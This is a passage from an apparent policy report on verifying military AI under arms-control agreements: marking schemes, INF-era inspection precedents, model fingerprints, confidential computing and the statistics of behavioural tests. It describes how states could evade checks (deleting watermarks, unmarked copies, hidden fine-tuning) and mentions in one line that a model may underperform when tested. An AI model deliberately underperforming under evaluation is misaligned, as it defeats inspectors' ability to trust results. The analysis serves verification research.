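The laws give quite different results for the models in earlier sections. The entries for design and power are estimates because no authority has published a decision on these models.

| Model | Design: specially designed or modified for military items? | Power: above the 2025 threshold? | Use: outside the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot for air combat | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes, while only armed forces use it |
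| Salute-LLM | Arguable | No | Only if its sale and use are purely military |
| Damage grader trained on natural disasters | Probably not | No | Only for the armed forces' own use |
| Largest closed commercial models | No | Probably, for some | Only for the armed forces' own use |

The design test comes closest to Hickey's idea, because a model with one military job is easy to classify. The test separates the AI pilot from civilian AI but does not clearly classify a general model with military training. The compute threshold does not separate military from civilian AI. The EU exclusion sorts every case in the table, but it classifies uses rather than models, so the same weights can fall inside the exclusion for one use and outside it for another.

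All of these laws rely on information that a rival state would not normally have. A licensing office can ask an exporter for its training data and technical specifications, but that office belongs to the exporter's own government. Training compute is probably the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, because very large training runs need large sites. The EU exclusion makes use slightly harder to judge from outside, because it frees purely military systems from the Act's documentation and registration requirements. That leaves less on record about the systems a rival would most want to know about.

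The legal lines are also easy to cross. Fine-tuning can turn an exempt civilian model into a military one in days, and the law may not apply if the work is done domestically. Changing how a system is used takes no technical work, although the EU Act does account for changes of use. Training a new model above the 2025 threshold would be slow and expensive, but an army can get a useful military model without doing so. The rules have also been short-lived. The control on model weights was never enforced, and the order against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks.

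## Vaynman and Volpe's proposal to mark military AI by agreement

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI deliberately different from civilian AI, for example by giving it a watermark or running it on special chips. Export controls and the EU AI Act have to classify AI systems as they already are, and many military and civilian systems are too alike to classify well. An army could keep its general models under this proposal if it marked them, whereas it would have to give them up under Alan Hickey's proposal to limit how general military models are. The idea came from an earlier study of why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others.

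### The dead zone for arms control

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, from firearms to cyber weapons. They split some technologies by period, giving 29 cases, and graded each case high or low on distinguishability and integration.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed distinguishability by asking whether a technology's military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. They assessed integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, because cheap technologies spread further. They graded military and civilian integration separately. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but only a niche civilian one, setting off avalanches safely.

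Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. States need close inspections of these technologies but have strong reasons to refuse them.

| Type of technology | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, niche | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart, widely used | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
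| Hard to tell apart, niche | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart, widely used (the dead zone) | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006 |

All 18 cases in which military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart led to some agreement, although victors imposed three of these agreements on defeated countries. Only 4 of the 11 cases in which the uses were hard to tell apart led to one. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking that its members comply.

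The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the grades themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. The summary table in *Dual Use Deception* gives chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same grades. For both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military integration is low and civilian integration is high. Yet the table places only biological weapons in the dead zone. If chemical weapons belonged there too, they would be a clear exception to the theory, because states do inspect them closely.

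The dataset also leaves out technologies that only make weapons better, such as electricity and semiconductors, and AI is largely this kind of technology. Vaynman and Volpe graded twelve of the excluded technologies for comparison. Ten were widely used and had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart. No treaty limits them, but the researchers do not count this as evidence for their theory, because states had little reason to want limits on electricity.

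Nuclear power and satellites show how integration can matter. In 1967, during talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry. But the inspectors would learn little about West Germany's armed forces, and their visits would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. The final treaty included inspections.

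Satellites were niche at first, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the 1980s, armed forces relied on them to navigate and find targets, and shipping companies used them too. The two superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information revealed by inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". Poor relations alone do not explain the failure, since the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, during the first round of talks.

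### From limiting AI to marking it

In their chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They reject an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, because its inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Daley (2026) is a little more hopeful in *Proving the Negative*. He places the largest training sites somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because outsiders can find them. Finding those sites would not help anyone detect a conversion as small as Salute-LLM's.

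In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should stop trying to limit AI itself and ask how it changes the weapons it goes into. The internal combustion engine and stealth technology made military machines look less like civilian ones, while digital computing made the two more alike. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make them harder to tell apart if nobody intervenes. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missile launchers to a self-steering cargo ship that still looked like any other.

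Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to create differences between military and civilian AI that the technology will not produce by itself. It isn't clear what the rules would cover. The chapter mostly discusses AI in weapons platforms, but it would require watermarks for "all defense applications". Rules limited to weapons platforms would leave out office tools such as GenAI.mil, along with most planning and intelligence analysis. Rules for all defence applications would put the same mark on a program that summarises policy documents and one that selects targets, so a rival would learn little from finding it.

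### How missiles and space launchers grew apart

The main precedent is the long-range rocket. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified intercontinental missile, and the United States later put Mercury space capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. The military and civilian programmes shared rockets and launch sites.

This helped defeat a 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles. The United States wanted to inspect factories for both missiles and space launchers, and to examine each rocket before launch. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that such inspections would not suit them either.

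Over the next few years, the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they put them in hardened underground silos or on special vehicles, and mostly used solid fuel, which is stored inside the rocket. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, so they built larger rockets and filled them with liquid fuel on open launch pads at well-known sites. By 1971 American intelligence could readily tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the missile talks of the 1970s. Spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered in its own right.

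The precedent shows that decisions about design and basing can separate two uses of one technology. However, nobody made these decisions to be recognised, and the chapter acknowledges that such choices were "often made for entirely different reasons". A missile on an open launch pad is easier to destroy, so each army had a selfish reason to base its missiles elsewhere, which kept them distinctive. A watermark gives an army no such benefit, so only the agreement would keep it in place.

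Long-range rockets also had few uses, while AI would remain deeply integrated even if every military system carried a mark. Marking could at best put AI in the same group as warships and armoured vehicles. States have limited those weapons many times, often without inspections, because guns and armour are visible from a distance, unlike a watermark in a computer file.

Differences that help separate military from civilian technology can fade. Iran has launched a satellite from a mobile launcher and tested a solid-fuel rocket for carrying satellites, and Vaynman and Volpe warn that missiles and space launchers may become hard to tell apart again. Military and civilian drones have already become harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe grade them as easy to distinguish until 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial licence and civilian models began to multiply.

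### The proposed marks

Vaynman and Volpe offer their marks as preliminary examples and leave the details to a future study. Owners must apply the marks themselves, so a secret system would normally have none.

The first is a watermark, a cryptographic code in each military system that an inspector could check. It would identify only the files the inspector was shown. If the code were stored beside the model's weights, the owner could delete it in seconds. A developer could make it harder to remove by building it into the weights, but the army could keep an unmarked copy. The watermark would be more useful after a violation came to light. If a rival recovered a crashed drone with an unmarked model on board, it would have evidence of cheating without arguing about what the model was for. The chapter makes watermarks optional for civilian systems, which seems unwise because a state could then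 hide military systems among marked civilian ones.

Distinct hardware would be easier to see. An agreement might require military AI to run on chips with special features, which an inspector could recognise by opening the machine and a rival could look for in wreckage. But commercial chips can run the same models, as they already do in drones over Ukraine, so an army that ignored the rule would probably get cheaper drones sooner.

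Isolated networks are the closest equivalent to the missile silo, because armed forces already cut off their most sensitive computers for their own security. Reconnecting them would expose secrets, so this difference should last. But isolation reveals little about the model itself. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT runs in isolation, but it may have the same weights as the commercial version. An inspector might confirm that a site has no outside connection without learning what runs there, and a company protecting trade secrets could build a similar site.

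If military and civilian models were trained on separate data, an inspector could learn a great deal about a model's purpose from its training data. But the finished weights contain no readable list of that data, so the inspector would depend on the owner's records. Armies would also be tempted to break a rule that kept ordinary civilian data out of military models, because general examples seem to improve military performance too, as they did for Salute-LLM.

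The last proposal is that military systems should explain their decisions in terms people can follow, with checkpoints for auditors, while civilian systems could stay opaque. Commanders have good reason to want explanations, but so do doctors using diagnostic models, so civilian systems might come to have the feature too. Researchers also understand large models too poorly to guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. If separate software produced the explanations, the owner could switch that software off without changing the model's weights. An inspector who read the explanations might also learn how a weapon chooses its targets, which an enemy would want to know.

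Hardware and isolated networks look the most promising of the five, because a rival might observe them without seeing the model. To check the other three, a rival would need access to files or records that the owner can select in advance.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe do not think one dominant country could impose such rules. AI does not depend on rare materials that would let a single state control its supply, and American limits on chip sales have not stopped Chinese firms such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They consider a deal between two powers too narrow because other countries and private companies also shape the technology. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) likewise see the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

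The alternative is an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards and audit military systems. Countries outside it would have to adopt the marks if they wanted advanced military AI or security guarantees from its members. The cartel is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports. The group kept sensitive technology from India until it granted an exemption in 2008.

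The leading states would join, on this account, because recognisable weapons help to deter rivals. They would also keep the option of limiting a particular weapon later if it became too dangerous or expensive. Companies have joined restrictive schemes in other industries for three commercial reasons:

| Reason to join | Precedent | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Certified wood sells for more, and large retailers insist on it | Armed forces pay extra for marked systems |
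| Fear of exclusion | American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year outside the Chemical Weapons Convention | Only companies that follow the rules can sell to governments |
| Help from governments | Customs agencies enforce the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds | Governments provide tools for detecting violations |

The Pentagon's behaviour so far gives little support to the first reason. The Pentagon has advertised its version of ChatGPT as familiar to commercial users, so it seems to want its AI to resemble the commercial product. Fear of exclusion may be a stronger reason, since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed how quickly a government can turn against a supplier.

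A cartel also works best with a few members that have similar interests, and China alone now has dozens of strong AI developers. Leaving most of them out would create a market for unmarked systems, while including them would make agreement harder. The cartel could do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an army could convert one to military use without marking it.

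### When the agreement might hold

Vaynman and Volpe set out the conditions for their proposal in a footnote. No leader should be able to keep a secret advantage for long, and cheating should bring only a limited gain. The first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) must therefore not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. They define AGI as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people in most economically valuable work. Disguising weapons that used to be easy to recognise must not bring a large or lasting advantage either. The rules must also not expose company secrets if doing so would weaken a participant's wider position.

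Estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months fit the first condition fairly well, but it is uncertain how much a state could do with a lead of several months. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring. The disguised cargo ship raises doubts about the second condition, since a navy that could bring missiles close to an enemy's coast unnoticed might gain a great deal from a single attack. The third condition is hard to reconcile with the cartel's audits. Vaynman and Volpe reject a nuclear-style agency because its inspectors would see too much, yet the auditors they propose would examine military systems and the places where developers build them.

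A state could cheat by leaving the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe answer that transparency rules become harder to evade once states have lived under them for a while. They note that Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But Iran also needed large plants and nuclear material, and someone converting an AI model for military use needs neither.

Other critics doubt that any agreement on AI can succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and economic competition each drive AI development, so a deal that settled one would leave the other in place. This is a stronger objection to slowing AI down than to marking military systems, because a marking agreement would still let cartel members build systems as powerful as they liked. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*,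 oppose AI arms control altogether and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Marking military AI would reduce that power less than limiting its abilities would, though armies would still have to pay for special hardware and admit auditors.

States could also agree on how they use AI without restricting the technology itself, an approach that Vaynman and Volpe themselves favoured in 2023. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Neither country had to mark or limit a model. However, a state may discover that its rival has broken such an agreement only after the damage is done.

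### Marked models and narrow models

Marking military AI restricts an army less than requiring narrow models does. A commander could keep a general model, so the main reason to refuse Hickey's limit would not apply. Developers also would not have to remove anything from civilian models.

Narrowness has an advantage over marking because a narrow model's purpose is evident from what it can do. An AI pilot trained for dogfights has no civilian use, whether or not anyone labels it, so a mark would add little. A mark would add more to a general model, whose abilities do not reveal its purpose. But an unmarked copy of that model could do all the same military work, and a rival who found many marked systems would still not know whether there were unmarked ones.

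Marking therefore does not separate military AI from civilian AI, and it was never meant to. It does more to make military AI visible, provided that the owner declares its systems or the mark is in hardware that a rival can examine. An undeclared military system with no mark looks like a civilian one until somebody catches it doing military work.

Some marks are more durable than others. An owner can delete a watermark or switch off an explanation almost at once. Replacing special chips across a fleet of drones would take longer, and an army would be reluctant to reconnect an isolated network. But even the more durable marks would not protect the agreement from a state that built a second, unmarked set of systems from the start.

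## How an inspector could check what a model is for

Watermarks and special chips identify only the military models whose owners choose to mark them. An inspector who suspects an unmarked model is military needs other evidence. American arms inspectors faced a similar problem in 1989, when they had to determine whether a closed canister held a banned Soviet missile or a permitted one.

### Two missiles in similar canisters

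The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles, which had three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km, but let it keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 km. The Soviet Union planned to base SS-25s at some of the old SS-20 sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in similar railcars and sat in canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

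At the Votkinsk factory, which assembled the SS-25, up to 30 American inspectors watched the exits day and night but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure the railcars, scan the missile through its canister and, eight times a year, have a canister opened. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the inspectors were looking for a difference of 20 centimetres. Lifflander (2015) recounts that in March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over whether the American X-ray scanner was ready for use.

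Inspectors at the missile bases counted the neutrons that nuclear warheads emit, which pass through a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team set the benchmark in the summer of 1989 by measuring known SS-20s and SS-25s, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to have opened, whatever the readings.

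Such a wide tolerance could work because the missiles' neutron counts differed so much. Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons a minute from an SS-25 and about 300 from an SS-20. Any reading between 50 and 150 would pass, so even a fairly large measurement error would not let an SS-20 through.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. Overall, the treaty worked well in its early years. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) reports that 2,692 missiles were destroyed.

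Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that something was absent, which is closer to an AI inspector's task. They measured objects that their owner had declared non-nuclear, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) quotes the rule that an object counted as non-nuclear if the average reading was no higher than an agreed number.

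### Why models have no neutron count

The neutron count was useful because it measured part of what made the missile dangerous. To pass an SS-20 off as an SS-25, the Soviet Union would have had to remove warheads or find a way to block the neutrons. The count also revealed little about how the warheads worked.

A language model's score on military questions might be the nearest equivalent to a missile's neutron emissions, but the score would be a poor way to tell military models from civilian ones. GPT-5, a commercial product, outscored Salute-LLM, so any limit low enough to catch Salute-LLM would also catch GPT-5.

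An inspector could instead compare a model with the civilian model it came from. Salute-LLM clearly outperformed Alibaba's civilian version, which would look suspicious. But the inspector would have to know which civilian model to use, and the owner might not say. Ordinary improvements in reasoning could also raise a model's military score without any military training.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a similar point about AI in general in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard, but AI inspectors have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Some researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

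### What an inspector could examine

Suppose a treaty forbids military training for any model that a state declares civilian. One state makes this declaration for a language model with 8 billion weights, which a freight company uses to plan deliveries and answer customers. A foreign inspector has to confirm that the model has no military specialisation, and could ask for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss | What it could expose |
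|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Military manuals or labelled pictures of weapons | Data that the owner left out of the records | Trade secrets and personal data |
| Compute records | The size and timing of large training runs | Fine-tuning on a few chips | What a company does with its data centres |
| Weights | Whether two copies of a model are identical | What the model is for | The model itself, if someone copies it |
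| Behaviour under test | Abilities that the test questions bring out | Abilities outside the test | The model's weaknesses and the inspector's questions |
| Place of deployment | Who is using this copy | Copies in other places | The location of military computers |

An inspector could probably learn the most about a model's purpose from its training data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states might define limits on military models as limits on data, such as limits on using weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, which is a serious qualification because their verification methods are meant for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months.

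An inspector could also miss a small amount of military data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check compliance with a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule might take very little computing. The military text added to Salute-LLM was equal to about 0.0003% of its base model's pretraining data. The freight company could prove that 99.999% of its model's data was harmless, and the remaining 0.001% could still contain that share of military text. The company could also leave the model unchanged and connect it to a separate collection of military documents, which no check of the training data would find.

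Compute records have a similar gap. Take 2,000 chips running for 60 days, which is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues consider:

2,000 × 60 × 24 = 2,880,000 chip-hours

If the inspector could account for this work to within 1%, up to 28,800 chip-hours might remain unexplained. The military training of Salute-LLM took about 166 chip-hours, so more than 170 conversions of that size would fit within the error. The company could also do the conversion on a few chips rented elsewhere, and its own records would not show it.

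An inspector can identify a model from its weights, even without understanding them. Software can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from the weights, and changing a single weight gives a different code. The inspector can compare fingerprints to check that the company is running the model it submitted for testing. The fingerprint does not show whether the model had military training.

The company would not want to hand over its weights, since a foreign inspector could keep a copy. A feature of some AI chips called confidential computing might help. The company supplies its encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted tests, and both approve the program that will run the tests on the model. The chip runs the program and releases only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy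 organisation OpenMined, but they expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing.

Confidential computing would limit what the inspector learns, much as the neutron detector did. But somebody still has to write a test that distinguishes military models from civilian ones.

Where a copy of a model is deployed is good evidence of who uses it. If the inspector found the freight company's model on an army's command network, its civilian label would mean little. However, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that armed forces may refuse to reveal where their chips are, because an enemy could then attack the chips. They suggest exploring data centres built in containers, which inspectors would check and fit with monitoring equipment before the army moved them to secret locations. That could work for the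 containers an army declares, but not for a copy of the model on an officer's laptop.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the inspector gives the freight company's model 300 tasks chosen to reveal military training, such as planning the supply of several units after a bridge has collapsed, and none of the answers shows any sign of it. How much this should reassure the inspector depends on how often such training would show in the answers if the model had it.

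If it would show on 1% of tasks like these, each task has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The table shows the chance for other rates.

| Share of tasks on which the training would show | Chance that 300 tests all miss it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The 300 clean tests are therefore fairly good evidence that the training would show on less than 1% of such tasks. They do little to rule out rarer signs. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the inspector would need about 3,000 tests.

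A rare ability can still matter, because an army chooses what to ask for. If a model has learned to plan artillery strikes and nothing else about war, that training may show on only one task in a thousand, but the army could ask for artillery plans every time.

This calculation also assumes that the 300 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the inspector is worried about. If all 300 concern supply, a clean result gives no information about the model's ability to do artillery tasks. A model may also perform below its true ability when tested.

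### How many alarms would be false

A treaty would cover many models, most of them probably civilian. Suppose states declare 1,000 models to be civilian, but 10 of them were secretly trained for military use. The inspectors' test catches 90% of the military models and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly military | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

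The test flags about 59 models, and about 50 of them (five in six) are civilian, even though it classifies most models correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of civilian models, slightly more than half of the flagged models would still be civilian.

A second test of the same quality would leave about eight military models and two or three civilian ones on the list. That estimate holds only if the two tests are wrong for different reasons. Both tests might well misclassify a model that a publisher trained on military history.

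Under the INF Treaty, a false alarm was easy to settle, because the Soviet side opened the canister and the inspectors looked inside. A model has nothing so simple to inspect. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or call for a temporary halt at a data centre. Each of these takes up the owner's time or exposes its secrets. The inspectors could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then they would probably miss more of the ten military models.

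### Models that nobody declares

A state that wanted to cheat would probably leave its military model off the list. This is hard to police because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it but has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work follows the rules, whether the declared data centres are also doing something else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 5% chance of finding a hidden site, the state will use a hidden site and face only that 5% chance of being caught.

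They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of the work they do | States may not trust the chip-makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
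| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors would probably need separate, trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
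| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find it hard to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think states would need fairly little preparation to start using the three layers that rely on people. The three technical layers need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them.

None of this was designed to catch someone training a small model. Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale computing partly because checking it could mean inspecting ordinary consumer hardware, and they see some benefit in limiting how far governments can intrude. The layers that rely on people would also be weak here, because a few trusted people could carry out a three-day conversion on two or three chips, whereas training a frontier model involves a large workforce, any of whom might talk.

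Two of the technical layers together might let inspectors account for even a small use of a frontier model, if its weights stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could decrypt them. It is too late to do this with open-weight models, because anyone can already get an unencrypted copy.

### Weapons and other devices that move

Harack and colleagues judged that inspectors could not yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. An enemy could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it, so its owner has a strong reason to refuse inspection.

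The owner of an armed drone could show an inspector the wiring to prove that the AI cannot fire the weapon. A computer somewhere else could still send the order to fire, although the drone would then need a link that an enemy could jam. The owner could also show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. Either proof would establish a limit on what the drone can do, but not whether its model was made for war. Even a weak computer could run a military model, since the small detectors that recognise vehicles over Ukraine need very little computing power.

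Checking the model itself is harder, because the owner can replace it after an inspection. Harack and colleagues describe a possible device that would show the fingerprint of whatever model it had loaded. Inspectors could check the fingerprint again later, perhaps even on wreckage, to see whether the model had changed. Hardware that can run only one model would prevent replacement, but it would also stop the army from improving its software, which few armies would accept. Both ideas are speculative, and Harack and colleagues knew of no working version of the required hardware.

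The owner could also keep encrypted logs of what its drones did and let a neutral body examine them after a war. This would help show whether the army had followed the law, but it would come too late for a rival that wanted to know beforehand what the drones were for.

Some devices already restrict their own use. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide a long-range missile. A receiver can apply this rule because it calculates its own speed and altitude anyway.

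Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore something similar for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A second processor, sealed in the same device as the AI chip, would report what the chip does or block forbidden work. States might use it to show each other that their drones need human approval for certain actions. In theory, it could also shut down a civilian chip that someone had put to military use. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is "dropping packages or bombs".

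These processors would need protection from tampering, starting at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device. Those are reasonable odds against large-scale tampering, but the chance would fall to 1% if only ten devices had been altered. Even that few could matter, since the Salute-LLM team used fewer than ten chips.

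Aarne and Petrie also leave open how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war breaks out. Such a swap would end the guarantee when a rival most needed it.

### Does computing power track military risk?

Computing power is probably the input to a model that comes closest to something an inspector could measure with an instrument. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want researchers to find out whether it could serve as a basis for arms control.

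Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that training with more compute raises certain risks more predictably in military AI than in AI generally. If so, states could limit the compute used for military models and leave the civilian industry alone. To test this, Fujimoto and Benz propose experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

The experiments would first need a definition of risk. In WARBENCH, the test of battlefield decisions, the best large model planned far better than the three small ones and stayed within the law far more often. The risk of making an enemy more capable therefore seems to grow with model size, but the small models were more dangerous if the risk is an unlawful attack on a hospital. WARBENCH compared different companies' models and did not isolate the effect of compute, so it cannot settle whether more compute raises risk.

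Researchers would also need to run matching experiments on civilian risks, because a close link between compute and military risk would not support the hypothesis if the link were just as close for civilian risks such as fraud. Ideally, they would train models that differed only in the amount of compute and test them all on the same tasks. They would also have to include small models with military training, which are the most likely exceptions.

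Drones are probably the hardest case for the hypothesis. The models that find targets over Ukraine are small, yet they help to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers. A compute limit low enough to cover them would also cover civilian detectors that count cars or look for fires. Compute may track risk fairly well in strategic planning but badly in target recognition, in which case a limit would be useful for only some military models.

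Limiting the rule to military AI also assumes that inspectors already know which models are military. Suppose an army fine-tunes a civilian model, which is how Salute-LLM was made. If the compute limit counts only the army's own training, almost any limit will allow this, because the fine-tuning uses so little compute. If the limit also counts the original pretraining, whether the army may use a model depends on how much compute a civilian company used to train it. States could enforce that by restricting the companies, which Fujimoto and Benz want to avoid, or by checking which models the army runs, which again requires inspectors to identify the military models.

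### Easier to test, harder to find

A declared model is easier to inspect if it is narrow. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a traffic authority's declared vehicle detector can pick out military vehicles. The inspector could show it 300 pictures of each of ten types, from tanks to missile launchers, and see which labels it returned. These pictures would cover much of what an army might want from the detector. The inspector could not assemble a comparable test for the freight company's language model, because it can take on any task that someone can describe in words. The traffic authority would also reveal less than the freight company, because its detector does only one job.

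The result might not stay valid for long, because somebody could fine-tune the detector after the inspector left. The authority would have to keep proving that it was running the same weights, which is possible in a monitored data centre but much harder on thousands of roadside cameras.

Finding an undeclared narrow model is far harder than testing a declared one. It may need only a few chips and a few people to train, and it can run on a cheap computer. A state that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared model, so better tests for declared models would hardly improve the chance of catching it. For most of the narrow models that armies use, narrowness therefore makes inspection harder overall. AI pilots are an exception, because an army can't use one in combat without an aircraft, and inspectors can count aircraft.

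Hickey's proposal would also require inspectors to confirm that no army was secretly using a general model. An army would need a large data centre to train its own frontier model or run one for thousands of staff, and a rival might find it. But inspectors would have almost no chance of catching an army that copied EdgeRunner 20B onto its officers' laptops, because that would require no training run or data centre.
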